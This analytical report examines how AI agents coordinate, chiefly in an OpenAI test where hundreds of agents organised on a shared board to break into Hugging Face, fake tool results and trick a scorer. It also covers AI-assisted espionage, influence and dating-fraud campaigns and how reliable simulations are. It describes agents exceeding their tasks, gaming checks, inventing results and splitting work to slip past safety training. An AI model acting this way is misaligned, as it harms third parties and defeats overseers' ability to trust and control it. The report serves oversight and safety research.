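Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. The investigators describe one agent that refused outright. They found between three and six that considered alerting a person, but none that did. In the DeepMind experiment with a flawed proof grader, by contrast, most of the agents that noticed the cheating opposed it. Most agents on the OpenAI board had come there looking for a way to cheat, which may explain some of the difference.

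### Who set the goal and who gave the orders

OpenAI had set each agent a separate task, but the agents came to share a goal because every agent with an impossible task stood to gain from a general method of tricking the scorer. No single leader set this goal or chose Hugging Face as the target. PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. Other agents took up the search, and the attack became the group's main project only when it began to produce results.

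Task assignment was partly centralised. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI withheld the end of the name). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. PHASEONE[big] then complained of duplicated effort and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that could be traced to PHASEONE[big].

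Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, which is a large share for one agent among 1,200. But the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face were other agents, including JAN183411. It had been the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and seems to have become a leader because of that breakthrough.

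Few of the agents' messages were orders. Of the messages and files from 7 to 13 July that the investigators could sort by type, about half were classed as sharing information or ideas, a quarter as questions, and only 5% as assignments, plans or instructions to wait or stop. The 5% figure is probably too low, because a program sorted the messages by their opening labels, and at least one assignment from PHASEONE[big] was labelled as a reply. By the investigators' measure of influence, the post that most changed what other agents did was a bundle of shared code rather than an order.

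### Who could talk to whom and who saw results

Any agent that found the board could read it and write to everyone. Agents started their messages with "zz", probably because the tool they used listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages at the top. They also addressed messages to particular partners and later set up personal mailboxes. Two agents appear to have invented mailboxes separately, a few hours apart. No other agent used the first one, but a few partners sent messages to the second, and other agents copied the idea when they saw a mailbox.

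This openness let agents learn from each other's results without going through a leader. At least three agents worked out how to fake a tool's output before a fourth announced a method, but only the fourth agent's method spread widely. It had posted code that others could run, while the two earlier agents that stayed active apparently had not. The investigators are not sure that this explains why only the fourth agent's method spread.

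The agents could not see whether a submission had passed, because each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and so could not report its score. This helps to explain why their false belief about the scorer lasted. The agents did correct each other when they had separate observations. For example, when one agent used very little data to predict the next restart of the test environment, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. But the belief about the scorer came from a paper that they could all read, and copies of one model are likely to misread a paper in the same way.

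### Roles and rules

The agents divided the work and developed rules for shared equipment. An "owner" took charge of a file or project, and agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block an action. Long-running agents acted as recruiters, persuading agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably make the recruits' own tasks fail. One volunteer promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told the volunteer that its chances were already lost and that the results would help hundreds of others, and the volunteer seems to have given in.

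The rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared store. When B's file disappeared and B did not reply, agent D hesitated to break the rule, looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so D uploaded a copy. B later returned and thanked D. In another case, an agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied, though both were already involved in hacking.

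In other cases the agents coordinated badly. One agent announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

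It is hard to tell how much the coordinators helped. Early attempts to get information back from the scorer had largely stopped by the time PHASEONE[big] assigned new owners and had them recruit volunteers, one of whom then learned part of the command that ran the scorer. PHASEONE[big] also appointed an owner to study the test environment's restarts, but that agent made little progress, and a different agent built the monitoring system that eventually worked. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. That is evidence that cooperation helped, but not much evidence about whether leaders did.

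### Losing the leaders and losing the board

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, probably because an outside process ended them. All 11 agents identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that morning. Activity on the board fell sharply, but OpenAI's timeline shows that the remaining agents continued the attack, collecting more credentials later that day and copying private source code on 13 July. By then another agent, CDA23, had become an important coordinator, mainly of a renewed attack on OpenAI's own software store.

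This is roughly what we would expect of a group that keeps its knowledge on a shared board and has nearly interchangeable members. The survivors could read what the lost coordinators had found and take over their role. But many ordinary members disappeared at the same time, so this was not a clean test of removing leaders. Wijk and colleagues also attribute the decline partly to the fact that the attack produced nothing useful for tricking the scorer.

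OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in the company's software store in May. Heavy use crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, before the attack, and this erased all the notes. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating through the new store by a different method.

The agents soon had a board again, but there is no sign that they were adapting to the loss of the old one. PHASEONE10841 did not know about a less popular board that agents had started a few hours before its own. The agents had probably learned to make boards in training. OpenAI says that its models learned to work together through an official messaging tool, that some improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and that training reinforced this improvising. New copies of a model could therefore rebuild a board without remembering the old one.

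The later shutdown is even weaker evidence about adaptation, because the agents had little opportunity to respond. OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages on 20 July, but it had begun stopping the ExploitGym tests the day before. The board had already outlasted many of its users. After 13 July, a later set of agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model used material left in the store to regain administrator access. Removing the members of such a group may therefore achieve little if their shared records remain.

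### Where the accounts disagree

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents want from Hugging Face? | Solutions to their tasks | Mainly information about the scorer |
| Did they succeed? | The group achieved its objectives | They had found no general way to trick the scorer by 13 July |
| Did they alter the records of their actions? | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | About 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool results |
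| When did the main board begin? | 16:01 on 8 July | About 23:00 on 8 July |

The reports may disagree about whether the agents succeeded because they count different things as the objective. The agents got into Hugging Face but did not get what they wanted from it. The starting times may differ because OpenAI dated the board from PHASEONE10841's test entries, which the agent made about seven hours before its first message to other agents.

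The disagreement about altered records is more serious, because both reports depend on those records. The faked results that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers cannot rule out subtler changes. They also had to accept OpenAI's redactions and could not run the research model themselves.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the investigators' analysis, and they worry that it exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They searched all the transcripts for team structures but had little time to read the results. The shares of assignments are therefore rough estimates, and we don't know how many agents followed leaders' orders or how often agents ignored them. The most useful next step for anyone with access to the transcripts would be to count this and compare projects with and without a coordinator.

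### Swarm, tribe or single mind

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face at first attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent". OpenAI's later report calls the attacker an "agent collective", and some of the agents called the group a swarm or a collective in their own reasoning. These descriptions suggest different ways of stopping such a group, so they are worth comparing with the logs.

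The agents acted more like a group than a single mind. They knew different things, duplicated each other's work and got in each other's way. They needed signatures to know who was speaking, and had to persuade one another to take part in an experiment. Some evidence does point towards a single mind. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and they often understood short, cryptic messages that seemed to lack context. PHASEONE10841 also passed its work to a near-duplicate of itself as if continuing one job.

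In a swarm, such as an ant colony, no member manages the others. Each responds to what is near it and to traces that others leave. This description fits how agents joined the attack in large numbers after a visible success, with over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period taking part. It also fits how mailboxes spread, but not the agents' use of named coordinators, assignments and vetoes.

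The word "tribe" fits the agents' names, shared rules and willingness to make sacrifices for others. Agents helped others without an obvious return, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. But the word also implies lasting membership and loyalty to insiders, whereas anyone who found this board could join, and most members were gone within days. Their helpfulness may also have come more from training in teamwork than from any bond formed on the board.

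Among human organisations, the group probably most resembled a large volunteer software project, where anyone can contribute, a few people coordinate much of the work, and their influence depends on others choosing to follow them. In the terms used for the simulations, the agents were peers who knew one another, with temporary leaders in parts of the group. Stopping such a group would require dealing with the shared board as well as the most active coordinators.

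### From a software test to social systems

In the attack, hundreds of agents formed a working group, with roles and rules, without anyone asking them to. They also influenced one another in ways that matter on a social platform. They copied visible successes, treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to join in, and pressed reluctant members to cooperate.

The attack is much weaker evidence about whether agents would deceive the public. The agents wanted to pass a test and had no audience to win over. They put a lot of effort into fooling automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about deceiving people. The high rate of joining can't be used to predict what an average agent would do, because it applies only to agents that had already found the board, most of them while looking for a way around an impossible task.

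The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products and given some agents far larger budgets than its customers get. In a later test, OpenAI found that running the research agents with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. This preliminary result is the company's own and concerns break-ins, not collusion.

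According to Wijk and colleagues, agents have improvised message boards in other incidents too, including some involving other companies' agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These cases make it less likely that the attack was a freak event, but most of them show misbehaviour in general rather than coordination between agents, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how often agents behaved as intended.

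The group was also less hidden than the covert human networks that researchers have studied. Its members wrote openly to a board whose host could read it. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an earlier board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

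## Influence, fraud and espionage campaigns that people ran with AI agents

In the campaigns that AI companies have exposed, people picked the targets and usually built a central system to direct the agents or accounts. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, nobody told the agents to break in. Several hacking campaigns used teams of agents with a leader. On social media, AI has mostly written material for accounts that people or ordinary scripts controlled. The companies' reports describe no clear case of agents coordinating on their own to deceive the public on social media.

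### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

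People chose the targets. The hackers' software then used Claude to break each attack into small technical jobs and give them to sub-agents, which were also instances of Claude. The software worked on several targets at once and kept separate records for each. At certain points it had to wait for a person to decide whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one published example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

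This resembles the commanding leader in the simulations, with people above it. But it is unclear how much of the leading an AI model did. Anthropic describes Claude as the orchestrator, but also says the surrounding software tracked the attack's progress and moved it from one phase to the next. If the software did most of this, we can learn little from the campaign about how well a model can lead.

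Dividing the work also helped the hackers get past Claude's safety training. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the hackers claimed to be security staff testing a client's defences. Peer agents that all knew the goal might have been more likely to refuse, although the agents in the fraud simulation knew their goal and almost never refused.

The agents kept files of what they had found, so one operator could take over from another or resume after an interruption. This supports the earlier prediction that a group can replace a lost member, even a leader, if its records survive. The main weakness was that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so people had to check what it reported.

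### What outsiders questioned

Anthropic's most quoted claim is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, but does not define a unit of work. In its two published examples, people contributed between about 1% and 14% of the working time. But they made most of the important decisions, so AI's share of the work is a poor measure of who was in charge.

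Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Murray also noted the low success rate, which invented results might explain, and doubted that the hackers could have made Claude much more reliable than it usually is. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security expert Kevin Beaumont also criticised the lack of indicators, and that the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

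Anthropic is the only source for the details of how the agents divided their work, and outsiders cannot check them without the logs. The company's motives do not make its account false. Murray did not dispute that hackers would keep using AI.

### Later hacking campaigns

Anthropic has since reported more campaigns of this kind, with indicators of compromise for many of them. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the scouting work among many sub-agents running in parallel. The group also ran 13 unsupervised agents that collected material from websites on a fixed schedule.

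A Russian espionage group used AI agents that adapted under central direction. The agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's tools and, if so, altered the tools until the products no longer detected them. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Ren and colleagues had argued that a shared controller limits how well agents adapt, but it evidently need not when the goal is narrow and the feedback is clear, as when a security product either flags a file or does not. Agents get much less informative feedback when they try to work out why a false story has stopped spreading.

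People who run AI agents can also organise themselves differently from their agents. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, as separate operators with similar aims but their own tools and methods. Each directed AI agents, so a loose network of people ran several centralised groups of agents.

In these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Giving agents more independence made attacks cheaper and faster, but did not reliably make them more harmful.

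### Influence operations

The same report describes nine influence operations. Anthropic rated the reach of eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays within one community on one platform) to 6.

| Operation | How people organised it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | A coordinator gave topics and talking points to a station's staff | 4 |
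| Iranian state-aligned propaganda | Three institutions planned separate campaigns | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person used a script and 29 Claude accounts | 3 |
| UAE-directed campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One person used standing instructions and about 300 social media accounts | 3 |
| French advertising agency's fake news network | One Claude account supplied about 70 websites, which over 300 X accounts promoted | 2 |
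| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | A central dashboard managed about 1,000 X accounts | 2 |
| Iranian opposition network | Several people used a shared AI agent | 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | One person produced posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Russian state media | Four people fed material to existing outlets | Not rated |

The campaigns that reached real audiences mostly did so through established media, such as radio and television. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic found attracted little engagement. Access to an audience therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of content. Nearly all the operations had some central direction, so they don't show whether a leaderless campaign would have reached more people.

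The ratings are also rough, and they do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The Bangladeshi operation received a 3 although Anthropic found no evidence that its content spread beyond the accounts that published it, while the French network received a 2 for a similar lack of spread.

In most of these operations, AI did the writing and some of the planning, but did not decide what each account should do next. The Bangladeshi operator used one script to prompt Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and a second script to schedule the videos. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a similar case from OpenAI, in which six X accounts posted comments from a batch that a single ChatGPT account had generated. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for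 code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

Such accounts look coordinated from outside, but they are not a group of agents. Suppose one script writes ten posts about the tap water and sends them to ten accounts. If account 7's version spreads, account 3 has no agent to notice it. Only the person behind the script can respond, by changing its prompt.

The Iranian opposition network came closer to using agents. Its members shared an AI agent platform where each workspace had long-term memory files listing banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. It also studied about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then impersonated him in live conversations with his contacts. But a committee approved content, and Anthropic does not describe agents in different workspaces coordinating.

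Shared files can partly replace a leader. Anthropic found that central instructions let people produce matching content without coordinating or even knowing one another. Such files make it easy to give everyone the same instructions, but someone has to edit them whenever events call for a change.

Anthropic cannot see most of what happens after content leaves Claude, so it could have missed agents coordinating on the platforms. Its report describes no such cases, but that is only moderate evidence that they are rare.

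### A fraud with thousands of AI personas

The best-documented case of AI agents deceiving people at scale is a network of more than 20 dating apps, which Anthropic attributes to a studio in China. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised its service as fully human. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more.

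The studio also used real gig workers, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media. Claude ran the AI personas without anyone approving each message, and sent roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. Its instructions set out a fixed series of conversational stages for each persona and barred it from ever revealing that it was automated. Other software faked likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

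The dating network was centralised, but its personas do not seem to have worked as a team. Anthropic does not describe them as exchanging messages, whereas scammers in the fraud simulation advised and vouched for each other. The network thus shows that a fraud can reach thousands of people without its agents colluding, but not whether collusion would have made the fraud more effective. Anthropic does not say how many users paid or how much they lost, so we can't compare the operation with the fraud rates in the simulation.

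As in the espionage campaign, the agents saw only part of the scheme. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the payment system was outside the conversations. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued to play the persona.

OpenAI's fraud cases involve less autonomy. In the scams that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compares, people used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously by a non-native speaker.

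### The forecast of malicious AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect influence operations to become much more autonomous. *Science* published their article as a policy forum in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keeps persistent identities and memory;
- coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
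- adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and people's responses;
- operates with minimal human oversight;
- can work across platforms.

The table applies this definition to three of the operations above. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Feature | French news network | Iranian opposition network | Dating apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities and memory | Lasting fake identities; no agent memory described | Yes | Lasting personas; memory not described |
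| Coordination with varied content | Yes, but through a central system | Yes, under shared instructions | Central system; no teamwork described |
| Real-time adaptation | None described | In live conversations | In live conversations |
| Minimal human oversight | Automated production | No, a committee approved content | Largely, for the AI personas |
| Several platforms | Websites and X | Yes | Several apps, all its own |

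None of the three clearly meets the whole definition, although each has several of its features. They mainly lack a group of agents that runs a campaign together and changes its approach without a person's help.

Schroeder and colleagues expect a shift away from central command towards groups that still have a centre. They describe one operator running thousands of personas that adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central node. The voting groups in Orlando and colleagues' election simulation worked in a similar way, pooling their results every five steps. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could become loosely governed "societies" with their own norms and division of labour. This is no longer purely speculative, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack developed both within days. However, those agents were not trying to influence the public.

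Most of the article's evidence concerns separate abilities that a swarm would need. The article cites research in which language models changed people's beliefs in the laboratory, and argues that AI tools can increase propaganda output without making it less credible. It cites a 2025 study by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli for the idea that groups of agents form norms. Its examples from outside the laboratory include deepfakes in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copied articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI companies would collect them as training data. These examples involve AI-generated content or mass duplication, and do not show that agents coordinated with each other.

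The article also discusses the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use this case to illustrate how cost and speed limit human campaigns, limits that AI could remove. But the French network had largely removed the cost of writing and still found little audience. The network was only a partial test of the forecast, since Anthropic disrupted it early and it showed no sign of adapting to its readers. Schroeder and colleagues also say the harms depend on platform design, commercial incentives and politics.

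### Which campaigns get caught

All these cases come from campaigns that someone detected. To appear in an AI company's report, a campaign normally has to use that company's model, attract its investigators' attention, and be interesting enough to publish. OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a broader study of hacking, which covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The most common use of AI in that study was to make offensive tools such as malware.

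This selection probably favours centralised campaigns. An operator who sends all the work through one account leaves a record of much of the plan with one company. Investigators linked the French network's 70 websites through their shared hosting and traced them to one account. They also noticed that the sites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. If agents ran on openly available models on separate machines, no AI company would have a comparable record.

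Even a moderate difference in detection rates could skew the public record. Suppose there were 100 campaigns with leaders and 100 without, and investigators caught 40% of those with leaders and 10% of those without. The public record would then contain 50 campaigns, 40 of them with leaders. Campaigns with leaders would make up 80% of the record, although they were only half of all campaigns.

The bias could also run the other way, for example when a leader works entirely outside the platform. Investigators can also catch fairly loose networks, such as the Iranian opposition network, whose members all followed the same playbook but did not share account infrastructure.

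Detection also affects what we know about reach. Companies that stop a campaign early keep its audience small, and an undetected campaign could reach many more people. To estimate how common each structure is and how many people it reaches, researchers would need to find campaigns in a way that does not depend on how they are organised. They could start by investigating a random sample of accounts on a platform.

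## What the simulations can and cannot show about real-world risk

The platform simulations use software to play the malicious agents, the platform and the public. This is reasonable for the malicious agents, which would also be software in the real world. It is much less clear that language models can stand in for the public, and how much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude.

### Four kinds of claim

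A simulation could support a claim that something can happen, that a certain mechanism causes it, that one kind of group does more harm than another, or that a certain amount of harm is likely.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the platform simulations supply |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of agents can do this | One well-recorded case | Good evidence that agents will try and can coordinate, none about how people respond |
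| This mechanism causes the harm | Experiments that change one component at a time and measure the step in between | Some, for reflection and private messages |
| Leaderless groups do more harm than groups with a leader | Groups that differ only in structure, across many runs, models and designs | One direct comparison, whose groups may have had unequal information |
| This much harm is likely | Results that match measurements of real people | None |

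The claim that agents will try to run scams needs the least evidence, and the fraud simulation is enough to support it, because its agents almost never refused. The simulation does not show that agents could defraud people. The network of AI dating personas is better evidence for that, because it dealt with at least 25,000 real users.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, point out that a simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary, because other mechanisms may produce the same pattern. For example, even if varied posts spread a false story widely in a simulation, a real campaign may have spread just as widely for another reason.

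Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the election simulation, also argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that stronger claims need stronger checks. They call for the least checking of simulations that explore what might happen, more for those that explain why it happens, and the most for those that inform policy, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions. A simulation used to advise platforms to worry more about leaderless groups than about groups with leaders would fall into the last category.

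A simulation can rank two groups of agents correctly even when its totals are too inaccurate to use. If simulated users are three times as gullible as real people, no matter which group approaches them, the error inflates both groups' totals but doesn't change their order. The ranking could be wrong only if the error is larger for one group than for the other.

### Changing only the victims

*When AI Agents Collude Online* directly tests how much the simulated public affects the results. The researchers kept DeepSeek-V3 as the model for the malicious agents and changed only the model that played their targets.

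| Model playing the users | Population fraud rate | Conversation fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 0% |

Using these rates to predict fraud in a town of 50,000 people would give 5,500, 2,000 or 500 victims, depending only on which model simulated the townspeople.

Chance accounts for some of the difference between the rates, which are based on 11, 4 and 1 victims. If each user's outcome were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 6% to 19%, 1% to 10%, and 0% to 5%. The gap between 11% and 1% is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the two Qwen models could be, though the steep fall in the conversation rate suggests a real difference.

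The researchers conclude that stronger models are more resilient. This is useful to know if AI agents are going to handle people's messages and payments, but it does not show which model is closest to a person. People may be more or less resilient than every model tested. A model could be harder to fool than a person because it was trained on countless descriptions of scams and never gets lonely, tired or desperate for money. It could also be easier to fool, because it loses nothing when it "sends" money and cannot call a relative for advice or simply forget to reply.

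The choice of simulated users could also change which kind of group looks more dangerous. Private coordination raised the population fraud rate from 17% to 41% when Qwen2.5-32B played the users. An increase that large would be unlikely if the users almost never paid, so the effect of coordination, like the fraud rate itself, depends on the simulated users.

Which type of group defrauds more people could depend on how many users are wary, as an invented example shows. Suppose trusting users pay a group with a leader 10% of the time and a leaderless group 15% of the time, because they find several different voices convincing. Wary users grow suspicious when many strangers approach them, so they pay the leaderless group only 2% of the time, compared with 4% for the group with a leader. If half the public is wary, the leaderless group defrauds 8.5% of people and the group with a leader defrauds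 7%. If four fifths are wary, the ranking reverses, with the leaderless group defrauding 4.6% and the group with a leader 5.2%.

Researchers could adjust simulated users until they fell for scams as often as people do, but this might not make comparisons between ways of organising a group reliable. Two simulated populations with the same average rate could react differently when one account vouches for another. For these comparisons, simulated users have to respond to coordination much as people do.

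### How researchers validate simulated societies

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate interacting people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable or seemed to match a familiar social pattern. Another seven used other checks only as supporting evidence. Some studies asked a language model to judge how humanlike the simulated people were.

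Even when researchers compared simulations with real data, they often tested the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg use the concept of "operational validity", which means that a model behaves accurately enough for its purpose. Simulations of social media usually aim to show how a platform's design affects its users, but researchers often validated them by checking whether the simulated posts read like real ones. For research on collusion, the relevant check would be whether simulated users respond as people do when several accounts push the same claim.

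The review also found that most studies relied on a single run and that none included the sensitivity analysis needed to judge its reliability. Ren and colleagues improved on the single run in their later study by repeating each experiment ten times. But repetition only measures chance variation within one design, so any flaw the simulated users share would recur in all ten runs.

Larooij and Törnberg also warn that models may replay events from their training data instead of reacting to the simulation. This could easily affect the misinformation experiments, which used false stories that had circulated in the real world, including claims that 5G caused the coronavirus. A model's training data probably contains many such claims along with their rebuttals, so its response may be a poor guide to how people would react to a false story they had never heard, such as one about their town's tap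 water.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that simulations based on language models fit neither of the two usual approaches to making a model useful. One is to calibrate the model carefully against data, which is difficult with agents this complicated. The other is to keep it so simple that anyone can see why it behaves as it does, as Thomas Schelling did in his model of residential segregation. Lazer and Friedman's simulation of problem-solvers in a network was also simple in this way. A similar model of leaders and peers could not predict harm on X, but it could show whether variety among agents is enough to give peers an advantage.

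### What OASIS's authors checked against real data

OASIS, the simulator behind the misinformation and fraud studies, is one of the better-tested systems in the review's sample. Yang and colleagues used it to recreate how 198 real Twitter posts had each spread among 100 to 700 users. They gave the simulated users the real users' profiles, earlier posts, connections and hours of activity. The simulated spread curves differed from the real ones by about 30% on average.

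The simulation had no consistent bias in the number of people who shared a post or in the largest number who shared it at any one step of the chain. But these results were averaged over all the posts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The simulated chains of re-shares were too short. Yang and colleagues suggest that their recommender and user profiles were too simple to capture the ordinary users who pass a post along.

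Short sharing chains might affect the comparison between groups with a leader and groups of peers. If stories in the simulation rarely travel far beyond the first people to see them, a group's success will depend more on how many people its own accounts reach directly. The simulation would then understate the benefit of a leader finding a story that strangers would keep passing on. Nobody has tested whether longer chains would change the ranking.

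The simulated users also followed the crowd differently from people. On a simulated Reddit, Yang and colleagues gave some comments an initial like or dislike. Agents and people behaved similarly after a like, but after a dislike, agents tended to add more dislikes or withhold likes, whereas people were more inclined to push the score back up. A dishonest group that attacks honest posts or sellers might therefore do more damage in the simulation than it would among people. The same tendency could help honest users bury false posts, so the net effect is unclear.

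Some behaviour appeared only in large populations of agents. When Yang and colleagues posted false statements, an initial dislike on a post did not affect how often 100 agents disagreed with it, but clearly affected how often 10,000 did. The fraud simulation usually had 110 agents and the election simulation had 50, so both may have been too small to show some crowd effects.

Ren and colleagues changed many of the features of OASIS that Yang and colleagues had matched to reality. They used invented users, random connections, a different main model, and the same average level of activity for everyone. Yang and colleagues had found that realistic activity patterns were essential for reproducing how posts spread over time. Yang and colleagues' validation is evidence that OASIS can imitate the spread of a post under favourable conditions, but it does not cover the modified version, and none of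 the checks involved a group of accounts working together.

### When the layout of a prompt changes the result

Ye and colleagues tested how easily small design choices can change a simulation's outcome. In one experiment, two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate in a round, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Ye and colleagues told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph in 30 runs and as a bulleted list in another 30.

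With GPT-5.2, agents that received the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those that received the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that the layout didn't matter.

This result complicates any comparison between groups with and without leaders, because a leader's orders add text to its members' prompts. Leaderless agents receive different text, such as their partners' reflections, or none. Some of the difference in behaviour between the groups could therefore come from prompt length and layout. Researchers could test this by sending leaderless agents a message formatted like an order but containing no instructions.

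Some design choices had little effect, such as how the Prisoner's Dilemma agents saw their past moves. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation interacted on a social network. How often they were active and how much they remembered had no significant effect on whether they mostly interacted with their own side. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share of interactions within their own side from 54.2% to 56.8%.

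The network made more difference. Making like-minded agents slightly more likely to be connected raised the same share from 46.2% to 54.2%, so the agents went from mostly engaging with the other side to mostly engaging with their own. Ye and colleagues say this should limit the claim to the networks tested. They do not treat it as a fault in the simulation, since real networks differ in the same way. By that standard, Ren and colleagues' main result, that leaderless groups did more harm, applies only to networks where everyone had roughly the same number of connections.

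Ye and colleagues consider the objection that results from language models, however robust, are not evidence about people. They reply that results which survive robustness tests deserve more weight than those that don't, even if they remain weaker than evidence from people. This seems right, but much of the objection still stands. Models from different companies learn from similar text and could all share a habit that people don't have, so a result could be very robust and still be wrong about people.

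### Likes, payments and beliefs

The misinformation simulation measures harm by counting reactions to posts, but most of the harm from a false story comes from what people believe and do afterwards. Someone can share the tap-water story to mock it, or stop giving their children tap water without reacting to the post.

The simulated users are instructed to like a post when they find it interesting or agree with it, so a like does not distinguish interest from agreement. Comments are more informative, because a simulated user has to state whether it agrees with the post. But the profiles that Ren and colleagues gave their users covered age, gender and personality and included no opinions about the stories in the feed, so there was no earlier belief to compare with the later one.

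OASIS can also be used to track changes in users' views. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues asked 196 simulated users for advice on a fictional writer's career every ten steps and tracked how the answers changed. Olejnik and colleagues' simulation measured how far the simulated public moved towards a campaign's goal. A misinformation study could similarly ask users whether the tap water is safe before the campaign, during it and some time after it ends. The answers would still come from models, but they would at least measure whether the campaign changed what users believe.

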